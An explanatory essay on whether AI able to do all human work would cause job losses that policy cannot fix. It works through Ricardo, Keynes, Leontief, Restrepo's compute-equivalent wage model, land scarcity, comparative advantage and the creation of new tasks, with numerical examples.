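# Whether AI that outperforms people would cause job losses that policy cannot solve

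## What the dispute is about

Most households live on wages. If artificial intelligence (AI) could do all paid work better and more cheaply than people, employers would have little reason to keep paying those wages, and most people would need another source of income. Economists disagree about how likely this is and whether governments could fix the resulting problems. The debate began about two hundred years ago, and most of the positions in it predate computers.

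The case for alarm is that AI could end the scarcity of labour that has kept pay high. During the industrial age, machines multiplied much faster than workers, so labour became scarce and pay rose about twentyfold. In *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, Korinek (2024) argues that AI able to do all human work would end this scarcity, because anyone could add to the supply of labour by building another data centre or robot. Pay would fall as the number of machines grew. In Pascual Restrepo's model, which Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek summarise in *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, workers end up with almost none of national income. Pensions and unemployment benefits mostly depend on having worked, so they would weaken along with wages. The gains would go to the owners of the machines, whose growing power could undermine the democratic institutions needed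 to approve any sharing of those gains.

The case for confidence starts with the fact that wages have risen since the eighteenth century even as machines have taken over one task after another. *J. R. McCulloch on the Effect of Machinery* (2019) recounts how the Scottish economist explained this in 1821. He argued that machines make goods cheaper, cheaper goods sell in larger quantities, and the larger output re-employs the displaced workers. Korinek cites a present-day writer, Noah Smith, who holds that comparative advantage will always leave people something worth trading. Confident writers can also argue that an economy in which AI did everything would be far richer than today's, so a modest tax on it could support a great many people.

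Korinek, who expects wages to collapse under full automation, agrees with the optimists on that last point. Wassily Leontief, a Nobel laureate who compared workers to horses, also thought that shorter hours and income transfers would probably solve the problem. A view about wages therefore does not settle what to believe about policy, and much of the dispute comes from treating the two questions as one.

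### Terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do all the economically valuable work people do, given enough computing power. Korinek defines it more narrowly, as AI that matches people at intellectual tasks, and assumes that robots that can do any physical work will soon follow.

Displacement is the loss of a job or task to a machine, whether or not the worker then finds other work. Unemployment is being without work while looking for it. Leontief (1979), in *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?*, noted that a million long-distance telephone calls had once needed several thousand switchboard operators and by then needed a few dozen. Nearly all those jobs had gone, but we cannot infer from that alone how many operators were out of work a year later. Displaced workers may also be worse off even when unemployment is low, since their new jobs may pay much less.

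The labour share is the part of national income that goes to people for their work. The rest goes to owners of capital, land and other assets. A worker's marginal product is the extra output an employer gets by hiring that worker, and in a competitive market it sets the wage. If one more baker adds a hundred loaves a day, a bakery will pay that baker at most what those loaves are worth, minus the cost of flour and fuel.

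A machine can raise or lower the marginal product of labour, depending on whether it complements workers or substitutes for them. A tractor complements its driver, since each is worth more because of the other, but it substitutes for a plough horse. Korinek writes the industrial economy as Y = A·F(K, L), where output Y depends on technology A, capital K and labour L. With AGI, he writes Y = A·F(K, L + M), where M stands for machines that do what workers do. Because L and M appear only as a sum, an extra unit of machine labour adds exactly as much output as an extra unit of human labour, so neither can command a higher price.

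The lump-of-labour fallacy is the belief that an economy contains a fixed amount of work, so every task a machine takes over leaves one fewer for people. Ricardo explained why this is wrong in *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*. Suppose a new machine lets the same workers knit four times as many stockings, but buyers want only twice as many. Half the knitters lose their jobs. But the capital that employed them still exists, and its owners will use it to make something else, because people's desire for comforts and ornaments has no obvious limit. Economists are right to raise this against anyone who counts today's jobs and subtracts those a machine could do. But it does not answer the argument about AGI, which is the claim that machines would do the new work too, even if the amount of work grew without limit.

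### From Ricardo to Leontief

David Ricardo, the leading English economist of his day, set out the stocking example to say that he no longer found it sufficient. In "On Machinery", a chapter he added to his *Principles* in 1821, he worked through a case in which a machine is profitable for its owner but still harms the workers.

Ricardo concluded that workers' hostility to machinery "is not founded on prejudice and error", because a machine can shrink the fund that pays wages without reducing its owner's profit. In his example, a capitalist who farms and makes necessities has £20,000, of which £7,000 is in buildings and tools and £13,000 is a stock of food and goods that supports his workers for the year. Each year they produce £15,000 worth of necessities, and he consumes the £2,000 profit. One year he has half the workers build a machine instead. He ends that year with a machine worth £7,500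 and necessities worth £7,500, so his wealth and profit are unchanged. But after he consumes the profit, only £5,500 is left for hiring, down from £13,000.

He qualified this argument heavily. He wrote that his example assumed a sudden invention, whereas real inventions come gradually and mostly draw on new savings. He also expected cheaper goods to let owners save more, and the added capital to hire people again in time. Discouraging machinery, he argued, would only drive a country's capital abroad. The example also depends on total output falling, so it is a poor guide to a technology that multiplies output.

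A letter Ricardo wrote that June is more relevant to the present question. McCulloch, whom Ricardo's older arguments had persuaded, had just claimed in print that "no improvement of machinery can possibly diminish the demand for labour". Ricardo replied that if machines could do all the work, nobody would demand labour, and "Nobody would be entitled to consume any thing who was not a capitalist" (*The Works and Correspondence of David Ricardo*).

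In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), John Maynard Keynes gave "technological unemployment" its usual definition, which is unemployment that arises because people find ways to save labour faster than they find new uses for it. He called it a temporary phase of maladjustment. He predicted that within a century living standards in progressive countries would be four to eight times higher, and that a fifteen-hour week might spread the remaining work. He worried that mankind, having evolved to struggle for subsistence, would be "deprived of its traditional purpose" once that struggle ended.

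US unemployment had crept upward since the Korean war, and many people blamed automation. In 1964 Congress created the National Commission on Technology, Automation and Economic Progress, made up of employers, union leaders and academics, to investigate. Its report, *Technology and the American Economy* (1966), blamed weak demand. Between 1953 and 1960 output had grown by only 2.4 percent a year, too slowly to employ a growing workforce whose output per hour was also rising. The commission estimated that an extra 0.4 percentage points of growth a year would have stopped the rise in unemployment. It wrote that technology "eliminates jobs, not work". In its view, technology affected which workers lost their jobs, but how many stayed unemployed depended on demand.

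Events supported this diagnosis. Growth rose to more than 4.5 percent a year after 1960, and unemployment fell from 5.6 to 4.1 percent by the end of 1965 while automation continued. But Congress had asked the commission to look only one decade ahead, and the commission's finding concerns machines that still left plenty of work for people. Even so, the commission recommended a guaranteed minimum income for families and public jobs for people no one else would hire.

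Leontief thought reassurances like the commission's would eventually stop being true. Ricardo had imagined a farmer who finds that the food for fifty men would be better used to feed horses. Leontief asked what happened to the horses when the tractor arrived. In a 1983 chapter, which the blog Fabius Maximus (2015) reprints, he argued that nothing guarantees a displaced worker a job in another industry, and that the market, left to itself, would treat surplus workers as it had treated surplus horses. Lower pay would only delay their replacement, as smaller rations of oats might have delayed the tractor, because machines keep improving and wages can fall only so far.

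The comparison of workers to horses is exact only where machines can replace everything a worker does, and Leontief made an exception for creative imagination. He had also written in 1979 that "human beings are not horses", since they can vote. He wanted them to vote for shorter working hours and for transfers that would keep family incomes rising.

### Five meanings of "unsolvable"

Someone who calls AI job losses unsolvable may mean any of five things, and the evidence for each is different.

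1. Society as a whole becomes poorer, so there is less to share. This happens in Ricardo's example, where the value of output falls from £15,000 to £7,500. Korinek expects the reverse from AGI. In a scenario that he built with Donghyun Suh, full automation arrives within twenty years and growth settles at 18 percent a year.

2. People cannot earn a living wage. In that same scenario wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete. Korinek and Suh also describe a path on which some tasks always stay with people and wages keep growing, so the claim turns on how much work machines can finally do.

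3. No feasible transfer could make the losers whole. This is a matter of arithmetic and administration, and it can be false even if wages fall to nothing.

4. The transfer is feasible, but governments would not enact it or would not keep it up. Walter Reuther of the car workers' union and four other members of the 1966 commission took roughly this view of their own decade. The problems, they wrote in a joint comment, would not be "unsolvable economically", and the obstacles were "essentially political".

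5. Income cannot replace what work gives. Keynes's dread of leisure belongs here. So does Korinek's remark that displacement would deprive workers of an important element of purpose.

### Could the winners pay the losers?

A simple example can test the claim that no transfer could be large enough to replace lost wages. Output starts at 100, of which workers receive 60 and owners of capital 40. AI then doubles output to 200 while the labour share falls to 20 percent, so wages fall to 40 and capital income rises to 160. A 12.5 percent tax on capital income would raise the 20 that workers lost. Owners would keep 140, three and a half times what they had before.

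The result does not depend on the labour share. Once workers are back at 60, owners get the rest of the output. That was 100 − 60 = 40 before AI and is the new output minus 60 afterwards, so owners gain whenever output grows. Economists call a change that benefits some people and harms nobody a Pareto improvement, and Korinek has this in mind when he says that "a small sliver" of AGI's extra output could compensate workers. The size of that sliver depends on growth, as other values show.

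| Output after AI | Labour share | Wages | Capital income | Transfer that restores wages to 60 | Tax on capital income | Left for owners (40 before) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 20% | 40 | 160 | 20 | 12.5% | 140 |
| 110 | 20% | 22 | 88 | 38 | 43% | 50 |
| 200 | 0% | 0 | 200 | 60 | 30% | 140 |
| 1,000 | 0% | 0 | 1,000 | 60 | 6% | 940 |
| 95 | 20% | 19 | 76 | 41 | 54% | 35 |

Compensating workers takes a small share of output if AI wipes out wages but multiplies output tenfold, and a large share if AI replaces workers while adding little to output. If output shrinks, as in the last row, somebody has to lose. The target is also modest, because workers who receive 60 in an economy of 200 have gained nothing from AI. To keep their old 60 percent share they would need 120, which means a transfer of 80, or half of all capital income.

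The calculation also treats workers as a single person. Suppose there are thirty workers earning 2 each, and only ten lose their income, leaving them with nothing. If the government can identify those ten, 20 is enough to compensate them. If it can't and pays everyone the same, it must give 2 to all thirty, which costs 60, or 37.5 percent of capital income, and most of the money goes to people who lost nothing. Korinek also thinks that housing, energy and food may become more expensive relative to what machines make, in which case 60 would buy less than before.

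Capital income may also fall below 160 once a government taxes it, because owners might build fewer machines, or build them in another country, as Ricardo warned. Leontief thought that raising hourly pay to make up for shorter hours would only lead employers to automate faster.

Some of the owners may already live abroad. If half of the 160 goes to foreigners whom the government cannot tax, the rate on the remaining 80 doubles to 25 percent. A country whose workers lose their export jobs to foreign-owned machines may have almost nothing to tax, and as Korinek points out, no established global institution redistributes income between countries on a large scale. For such a country, the claim that no feasible transfer exists could be true. A country where the owners live could easily raise enough money, but a majority would still have to vote for the tax and keep voting for it.

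## How wages are set when machines can do every job

Whether the owners of machines could afford to compensate workers depends on how much output grows and how much of it workers still earn. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models both in an economy with AGI and ever more compute. It finds that output would grow as fast as compute, while a worker's pay would end up at or below the cost of the compute that could replace that worker. Restrepo, a Yale economist, sits on the Economic Advisory Council of the AI company Anthropic.

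### Work by people and work by compute

Restrepo models the economy as many kinds of work. The amount of each kind done is X = L + Q/α, where L is the labour people put in, Q is the compute used for that work, and α is the compute it takes to match one unit of labour. If matching an hour of accounting takes 50 units of compute, α is 50, and 200 units of compute add as much accounting as four hours of labour. The same formula covers physical work, where Q is the energy and computing that drive a robot. Output depends on all the kinds of work and has constant returns to scale, which means that doubling the amount of every kind doubles output.

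He then assumes that AGI exists, so α is finite for every kind of work, though it may be so large that nobody would bother to automate the work. He also assumes that total compute, while limited at any moment, grows without bound.

Restrepo applies the first assumption even to therapy, arguing that enough compute could make up for the missing human touch. In *Discussion*, a reply to his chapter, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) doubt that compute could replace an athlete, because people value sport for human struggle and achievement. They add that this may not matter much for growth, which only requires that machines can do enough of the work for output to keep rising.

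Restrepo calls work a bottleneck if output can grow indefinitely only when the amount or price of that work does too. Growing food, producing energy and maintaining infrastructure are likely examples. He calls work supplementary if output can grow indefinitely while the amount and price of that work both stay within limits. He guesses that this group includes crafts, hospitality, judicial work and academic economics.

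### Why compute takes over every bottleneck

Since AGI can do all work, an economy with enough compute can raise output without limit. If firms left one bottleneck entirely to people, the limited number of people would keep the amount of that work fixed, and its price would rise without limit. The value of compute in its other uses would not rise, because each additional unit is worth no more than the last. Eventually a firm would gain by moving compute into the bottleneck. Supplementary work can remain unautomated, because its price may never rise enough to make automation worthwhile.

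In his conference slides, Restrepo imagines AI making bread while people make wine, and asks what good a world with plenty of bread and no wine would be. To put numbers on his example, suppose output is 2√(bread × wine) and each unit of bread or wine takes either one worker or one unit of compute. Without compute, a hundred workers make 50 units of each, so output is 100 and each worker earns 1.

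The economy then gains 9,900 units of compute that can make only bread. All the workers move into wine, which has become scarce, and each earns about 10. Then firms learn to make wine with compute. An extra unit of wine is worth about 10 and an extra unit of bread about 0.1, so firms shift compute from bread to wine until the economy produces 5,000 of each.

| | Output | Total wages | Income from compute |
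|---|---|---|---|
| No compute | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 9,900 units of compute, bread only | 1,990 | 995 | 995 |
| 9,900 units of compute, bread and wine | 10,000 | 100 | 9,900 |

The middle row resembles the industrial age, with pay rising even though the labour share falls from 100 to 50 percent. In *Resolving the automation paradox*, Autor and Kausik (2026) find this pattern in real data. They estimate that the falling labour share accounted for 16 percent of US real wage growth between 1954 and 2019, and that further automation should still raise wages in all twelve industrialised countries they examined. But their evidence comes from economies like the one in the middle row, so it cannot show what happens to wages once machines can make the wine.

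### What a worker is worth in compute

Once compute does every kind of work, we can measure people's work in units of compute. A worker doing a task that would take 50 units of compute to replicate (an α of 50) contributes as much as 50 extra units of compute would. Workers add most to output by doing the task within their skills that would take the most compute to replicate. Restrepo calls that amount of compute the worker's compute-equivalent units, or CEU. A nurse who could do paperwork worth 5 units or bedside care worth 80 would do bedside care and have a CEU of 80.

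Adding these amounts to the stock of compute gives a single pool of resources. Because of constant returns, doubling the pool doubles output, so output is simply a constant multiple of it:

Y = A(Q + ΣCEU·H)

H is the number of workers with each skill, the sum runs over all skills, and A is the output from one more unit of compute. Before full automation, more compute could make each worker more valuable, as it did for the winemakers. After full automation, total output is just the sum of what compute and workers contribute, so more compute doesn't change each worker's contribution.

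The wage is therefore A·CEU. An employer who had to pay more would rent compute instead, and competition between employers keeps the wage from settling lower. People in supplementary work that nobody has automated earn less than A·CEU, since at that wage automating the work would become profitable. Such work can provide steady employment, but its pay cannot keep rising indefinitely.

Wages need not fall to zero when machines are better at everything. In *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages*, Trammell (2025) responds to the common worry that nobody will hire a person at a decent wage if a robot can do the same work for a kilowatt-hour of electricity. He argues that with constant returns, a kilowatt-hour that could do so much would be very valuable, power plant owners would charge accordingly, and the worker's output would be worth as much as before.

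With A and CEU both equal to 1 and 100 workers, more compute has the following effect.

| Compute | Output | Total wages | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200 | 100 | 50% |
| 900 | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |
| 9,900 | 10,000 | 100 | 1% |

Wages never change, and the labour share tends to zero only because everything else grows. How quickly it falls depends on how much compute the world has relative to its people. Restrepo estimates that a human brain performs between 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁸ operations per second, and all the world's computers about 10²¹. If replacing a person takes as many operations as a brain performs, eight billion people are still worth thousands of times more than today's computers. Compute would have to grow roughly a millionfold on the low estimate, or a billionfold on the high one, before the labour share fell to 1 percent.

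Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, cite an estimate that the stock of Nvidia's AI chips has doubled about every ten months for six years. At that pace, a millionfold increase takes 17 years and a billionfold increase 25. Thompson and colleagues object that Restrepo takes compute growth as given, even though someone has to pay for it. Processor performance per dollar improved by 48 percent a year in 1994–2004 but by 8 percent a year in 2008–2013, and without such improvements each doubling of compute costs twice as much as the previous one. If further investment became unprofitable when compute reached 100 in the table, the labour share would stay at 50 percent.

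### The no-AGI zone

Restrepo also proves that workers as a group do not lose. Suppose total wages were 100 before AI and are only 60 afterwards. Take a representative tenth of the workforce and send them to a zone without AGI, where they produce as people did before. With constant returns, a tenth of the old workforce makes a tenth of the old output, which is 10. The rest of the economy loses what those workers added, which is a tenth of 60, or 6, so total output would rise by 4. But competitive markets already arrange production to maximize output, which means total wages cannot be 60. The same reasoning rules out any total below 100.

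The proof works even if nobody moves to the zone, but moving there has to be a real option. That requires several conditions to hold.

- Production has constant returns to scale, so a small group can be as productive per head as the old economy was.
- Labour and compute are the only scarce resources.
- Markets are competitive and pay workers their marginal product.

The result also applies only to total wages. If half the workers in the example had a CEU of 1.8 and the other half 0.2, the total would still be 100, but half the workforce would earn a ninth as much as the other half. Caselli and Manning (2017), in *Robot Arithmetic*, had already reached a similar result about average wages with a different argument. They point out that everyone gains if workers can freely choose their occupation, or if the workers who gain compensate those who lose.

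Restrepo's theorem guarantees only that total wages won't fall below their level in an economy with no compute. Thompson and colleagues note that people already work in a partly automated economy, and they see no assurance that going from there to full automation would benefit them. The bread and wine example supports their point. Total wages never fall below their original 100, but they fall by about nine-tenths, from 995 to 100, when compute becomes able to make wine. This seems to me the discussants' most damaging point, because it holds even if all of Restrepo's assumptions are true.

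### When land is scarce

Now suppose production also needs land, which is in fixed supply. Let output be Y = T^0.2(Q+H)^0.8, where T is land, Q is compute, and H is the number of workers, each worth one unit of compute. Landowners receive 20 percent of output. Workers and owners of compute divide the other 80 percent in proportion to what they supply. With 100 units of land and 100 workers, incomes are as follows.

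| Compute | Output | Total wages | Income from compute | Land rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 80 | 0 | 20 |
| 100 | 174 | 70 | 70 | 35 |
| 900 | 631 | 50 | 454 | 126 |
| 9,900 | 3,981 | 32 | 3,153 | 796 |

Output rises fortyfold and total wages fall by 60 percent. The no-AGI zone no longer protects anyone, because the people in it need land to work on. Ten workers who wanted to live as before would need ten units of land. In the last row, land rents for about 8 a unit, so they would owe about 80 in rent and produce 10. The economists Benzell and Fradkin raise the same objection in their podcast episode *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?* People who go to the forest to make a living may find that AI has already used the wood.

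Restrepo acknowledges the exception. He expects AGI to help expand the supply of land and energy, and he shows that even if it did not, wages and rent combined would still rise. In the example, they rise from 100 to 828. Workers would be more than eight times as rich if each owned an equal plot, but 60 percent poorer if they were all tenants. Restrepo writes that "we own these other factors just as we own labor", which is true of society as a whole but not of tenants.

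A land share of 20 percent is high for a modern economy. Trammell and Korinek put the share of all natural resources below 5 percent and see no appreciable rise. With an exponent of 0.05 instead of 0.2, the same increase in compute would cut wages by 21 percent, and a 26 percent improvement in general productivity would offset the fall. With a land share of 20 percent, productivity would have to rise to two and a half times its original level.

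Wages may also keep rising if machines are slightly imperfect substitutes for people. The elasticity of substitution measures how readily firms swap one input for another when relative prices change, and it is infinite for perfect substitutes. Trammell and Korinek's condition implies that, with land's share at 5 percent, more machines raise wages as long as the elasticity is below 20. With land's share at 20 percent, the limit is 5. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) has a similar threshold, about 3, for a model in which ordinary capital takes the place of land. Today's elasticity between capital and labour is probably no higher than 1, which leaves a wide range in which machines could replace people in most uses and still raise wages.

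Thompson and colleagues mention that the fixed resource could be something other than land, such as rare earth minerals or positional goods, which people value because others cannot have them. One example of a positional good is the best view in town, which more compute cannot provide to everyone.

### When robots draw capital away from workers

Wages can fall even if no resource is in fixed supply. Restrepo's proof leaves this case out because compute is the only capital in his model. Trammell and Korinek describe an economy with two sectors. Robots produce goods by themselves in one sector, and people work with equipment such as lathes and trucks in the other. When robots become more productive, investors earn more from another robot than from another lathe, so they let the lathes wear out. The people who used them then produce less. If equipment earns a third of the income in the human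 sector, doubling the productivity of robots cuts wages by about 29 percent, unless technology in the human sector also improves.

Caselli and Manning noticed that a rise in the interest rate could lower wages, but they saw no reason why new technology would raise the interest rate. In the two-sector model, it does so because robots that earn a high return raise the return that every other investment has to match. How much this matters depends on whether inventors keep improving tools that people use once tools that work without them are more profitable.

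### Could wages fall below subsistence?

Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, thinks wages could fall too low to buy a person enough food. He guesses the chance is about one in three within twenty years and two in three within a hundred.

Barnett worries that, in the near term, AGI could multiply faster than the factories, roads and railways it works with. In a standard model where capital earns a third of income, a hundredfold increase in the effective workforce with no new capital cuts wages by 78 percent. But Barnett concedes that AGI would also build factories and speed up invention, and he thinks wages might well rise for many years after it arrives.

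He argues that invention must eventually run out. Productivity growth of 1 percent a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10¹²⁹, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once progress slows, each additional machine makes land and energy scarcer, and nothing offsets the resulting fall in wages. Growing populations lowered wages in the same way before the Industrial Revolution, because the supply of farmland was fixed. Korinek draws the same parallel in his lecture *The economics of transformative AI*, describing land as the bottleneck for most of history and labour as the bottleneck since the Industrial Revolution.

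In the old economy, the cost of staying alive set a floor on wages. If wages fell below it, people died, labour became scarcer and wages recovered. With AGI, the floor is the cost of running a machine that does the same work. Barnett expects that to be less than the cost of keeping a person alive, because people tire and did not evolve to be productive employees. He adds that comparative advantage does not protect workers, because it guarantees gains from trade but puts no lower limit on wages.

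The land example counts against him only if wages are measured in goods of every kind, and a hungry person needs food. By that measure, at a land share of 5 percent, the workforce would have to become about 10³⁴ times larger to cut wages to a fiftieth of their old level. Wages measured in land fall much faster. In the example with a land share of 20 percent, total wages are enough to rent 400 units of land before there is any compute, and only 4 once compute reaches 9,900. This hundredfold fall is the same whatever land's share of output, because it depends only on how many machines compete for the land. A worker could therefore afford far more software than before, but much less of anything that takes land to grow. Whether that means hunger depends on how much food AI can get from a given area, and on whether data centres and solar farms would compete with farms on a large scale. Trammell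 and Korinek note that people use energy at less than a five-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight reaches the Earth, so the limit may be very far off.

Barnett and Trammell disagree less than their titles suggest. In a comment on Trammell's post, Barnett observed that they had set out almost exactly the same conditions for wages to fall. Barnett considers those conditions fairly plausible in the long run. Trammell thinks constant returns are a reasonable approximation as long as the economy is not too different from today's. He also warns against using any of these models to predict a wage level. Korinek and Suh's calculation gives a low wage after full automation, but Trammell argues that an equally reasonable setup could give almost any answer.

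Benzell thinks there is about a 70 percent chance that average real wages will be higher a century after AGI than they are today, and Fradkin puts the chance at about 80 percent. These are guesses, as are Barnett's. According to the theory, the outcome depends mainly on how scarce land and energy become, how closely machines can replace people, and where investment goes.

### Enough income, but not through wages

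None of these models supports the claim that society would be too poor to help. In the worst row of the land example, workers need another 48 to get back to their old wages of 80, which is 1.2 percent of the 3,949 that the owners of land and compute receive. Trammell expects that even if wages held up, most people would eventually live mainly on investments or redistribution, because wages would be such a small share of economic output.

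Employers now share the proceeds of growth with workers because labour is scarce, and in the models it no longer is. In Restrepo's economy, growth comes from compute, whose owners could expand output a hundredfold without having to pay anyone more. He suggests either paying everyone an income out of the gains or treating compute as a public resource, like land, and distributing what it earns. Fortune (2026), reporting on his paper, calls the question of who owns compute the defining political and economic challenge of the AGI era. It quotes Larry Fink, the head of the investment company BlackRock, warning that AI could concentrate wealth further in a country where the richest 1 percent of households already own more than the bottom 90 percent.

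Thompson and colleagues warn that if those owners also gained overwhelming political power, workers might be paid less than their marginal product, whereas all the calculations above assume they receive it. *Life after work* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) is much more hopeful. It was written for Mechanize, a company that wants to bring about full automation as soon as possible. Barnett and colleagues expect wages to collapse but most people to become far richer, because many families own a house or a pension fund and rich countries have spent a growing share of income on social programmes for a century. They accept that people who own almost nothing could starve if they had only their wages to live on, but consider this risk quite small for citizens of high-income democracies.

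## Which work could remain for people

Barnett and colleagues expect most people to stop living on wages. Other writers think people would keep their jobs even if machines did everything better. Their best-known argument comes from the theory of international trade.

### Comparative advantage

People have a comparative advantage in work for which they give up less other output than AI does. Suppose a server running AI can produce 10 engineering designs or teach 4 lessons in an hour, while a person can produce 1 design or teach 2 lessons. The server is better at both, but it gives up 2.5 designs for every lesson it teaches, while the person gives up only half a design. The person therefore has a comparative advantage in teaching.

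Now suppose there are ten servers and ten people, and customers want 20 lessons an hour. If the servers do all the work, five of them teach and the other five produce 50 designs an hour. If the people teach instead, all ten servers can work on designs, and output rises to 100 an hour.

Smith (2024), in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, applies this reasoning to compute. In his example, the same compute could provide either a medical appointment worth $1,000 or engineering worth $2,000, while a human doctor provides an appointment worth $200. The compute should go to engineering, so the doctor keeps her job even though AI is five times better at it. Smith thinks this holds however much compute there is, because a richer society would want more of what AI does best, and compute would remain too valuable to spend on lesser uses. He imagines people rich enough to happily pay $300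 for a haircut.

The argument is weaker when there is far more AI than there are people. Suppose there are now 1,000 servers, and customers want 2,000 lessons an hour. The ten people can still teach only 20, so 495 servers have to teach the rest. Similarly, even if a tiny country grows only rice, a huge trading partner still has to grow most of its own. The cost of compute then caps pay, as in Restrepo's model. A lesson from a server costs 2.5 designs, so a teacher who gives two lessons an hour earns 5 designs an hour.

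A wage of five designs is still good for someone who could make only one alone. Whether the wage then rises or falls depends on what AI gets better at, as the table shows for an economy in which servers do both kinds of work.

| What a server can do in an hour | Price of a lesson | Best job for a person | What an hour's pay buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 designs or 4 lessons | 2.5 designs | Teaching | 5 designs or 2 lessons |
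| 100 designs or 40 lessons | 2.5 designs | Teaching | 5 designs or 2 lessons |
| 100 designs or 4 lessons | 25 designs | Teaching | 50 designs or 2 lessons |
| 10 designs or 40 lessons | 0.25 designs | Design | 1 design or 4 lessons |

If AI becomes ten times better at everything, pay doesn't change. If it improves only at design, teachers gain. If it improves only at teaching, people do better to switch to design, and their pay buys twice as many lessons as before but a fifth as many designs. Smith worries about the switching itself, because if AI took over medicine for ten years and was then put to more valuable use, the medical schools would have closed by the time anyone needed human doctors again.

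Comparative advantage also doesn't determine how many jobs there are. *On comparative advantage and AGI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that people still keep horses for entertainment, but far fewer than they kept before the car. In *What will remain for people to do*, Susskind accepts that an economy with AGI would leave some tasks to people but, like Barnett, sees no guarantee that those tasks would pay enough to live on.

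When Smith reposted his essay in 2026, he stressed that he had claimed only that good jobs were possible. They depend on something that limits AI without limiting people. The difficulty of making chips may be such a limit, since the cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years. Energy and land do not meet this condition because people need them too. Smith says horses lost out because they competed with motor vehicles for city land and for the time of the people who looked after them. He therefore wants laws to stop data centres from taking too much land and energy, so his case for jobs partly depends on policy.

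### New tasks

People have always found new things to do, which is another reason for optimism. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo describe automation as a race between two effects. The displacement effect lowers labour's share of income when machines take over tasks from people. The reinstatement effect raises it when new tasks appear in which people have the advantage.

Suppose an economy has 100 equally valuable tasks and people do 60 of them, so the labour share is 60 percent. Machines then take over six, and the share falls to 54 percent. If 15 new tasks appear and people do all of them, people have 69 tasks out of 115, and the share returns to 60 percent. If machines do all the new tasks instead, the share falls to 47 percent.

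*New Frontiers* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2024) measured how much new work has appeared in the United States. It drew on an index of about 30,000 job titles that Census Bureau staff use to classify what people write on their forms. When staff repeatedly find a title that fits nothing in the index, their managers decide whether to add it. The study compared successive editions from 1930 to 2018 and excluded titles that merely reworded old ones. It counted "Technician, fingernail", added in 2000, but not "Software applications developer", because the index already had "Software developer".

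The researchers estimate that roughly 60 percent of Americans working in 2018 had job titles that the Census Bureau had added since 1940. The figure was 74 percent for professionals and 46 percent for production workers. These numbers are approximate because the Bureau does not count how many people hold each title, so the researchers assumed that if half the titles in an occupation were new, half its workers held them. A new title also does not necessarily mean new work. "Sommelier" entered the Bureau's index in 2010, but people had been recommending wine in restaurants long before.

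To find out where new work comes from, the researchers also compared the text of every US utility patent from 1920 to 2018 with descriptions of jobs. They classed a patent as automation if it resembled the tasks workers perform. If it resembled what an occupation produces, they classed it as augmentation, meaning that it could make the workers' output better or more varied. For example, they counted a patent for an automatic mail-sorting machine as automation of mail handlers, and one for a way to strengthen fingernails as augmentation of nail technicians.

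New job titles appeared in occupations where technology augmented workers more. Automation did not produce new titles, and it reduced employment in the occupations it affected. To check that inventions caused these changes, Autor and colleagues looked at patents that followed from breakthroughs two decades earlier, and found the same pattern. This is evidence against the idea that the machines that replace workers also create their next jobs, since the new jobs came from other inventions and from growing demand.

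Between 1940 and 1980, much new work was in factories and offices, at middling pay. Since 1980, it has mostly been in well-paid professions or poorly paid services, and people without a college education have mainly got the service jobs. The researchers also found signs that automation has become more damaging to employment since 1980, while augmentation has not become more helpful, but they say their measures are too rough to settle this.

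All of this happened when people could learn new work before anyone could build a machine to do it. The blog Jabberwocking objects that AGI could do the new jobs too, and Susskind notes that the hopeful outcome in Acemoglu and Restrepo's model depends on people keeping their advantage in new tasks. The Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, divides the debate over AI and jobs into two questions: when AI will do many tasks reliably, and how strongly the economy will create new jobs. With AGI, the answer to the first question would largely determine the answer to the second, because AI could also do the newly created work.

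People might still have a head start if AI needed time to learn each new task. The 60 percent figure implies that a little over 1 percent of work moved into new titles each year. At that pace, a two-year head start would leave people ahead of machines in only about 2 percent of work at any time. Most people could be employed this way only if new tasks appeared many times faster than they ever have.

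### Weak links

If AI can do almost everything, the few tasks it cannot do may become very valuable. The space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986 because a rubber seal failed in the cold, and the quality of the other parts made no difference. Economists call such a part a weak link, and Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that most production has them. We each have about 100 million times as many transistors on our desks as people did in the 1970s, but we are not 100 million times more productive, because someone still has to decide what to compute.

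Baumol's cost disease is the effect of weak links on prices. Machines have made cars much cheaper to build, but a haircut takes as long as it always has. Barbers' pay has to keep up with pay elsewhere, or nobody would cut hair, so haircuts become expensive relative to cars and take up more of people's spending. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied this idea to AI in a 2019 paper. Charles Jones describes it as one of the paper's two main themes in his 2025 slides for the Hoover Institution.

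Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, work out how much weak links matter. Suppose machines can suddenly do some set of tasks in unlimited amounts for nothing, and those tasks used to account for a share s of all spending. Output is then multiplied by

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

where σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. They use a σ of 0.3, which means that plenty of one task does little to make up for a lack of another. Software is about 2 percent of the US economy, so free and unlimited software would raise output by less than 1 percent. If AI did all cognitive work, which they put at a third of the economy, output would rise by 19 percent.

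The rest of the economy would receive all of that larger output, because nobody would pay for something free and unlimited. Its income would rise 78 percent, from 67 to 119. Electricians and care workers would do very well, at least until former office workers began competing for their jobs.

Some evidence suggests that machines do become cheap in this way. In AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs*, the economist Benjamin Jones notes that computers are everywhere, but US business investment in computer equipment and software peaks at around 4 percent of GDP. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training radiologists, since AI would soon read scans better. There are now more radiologists, and they earn more, which Jones attributes to the other tasks in their job. He expects Uber drivers to fare worse, because a self-driving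 car can do all of their tasks.

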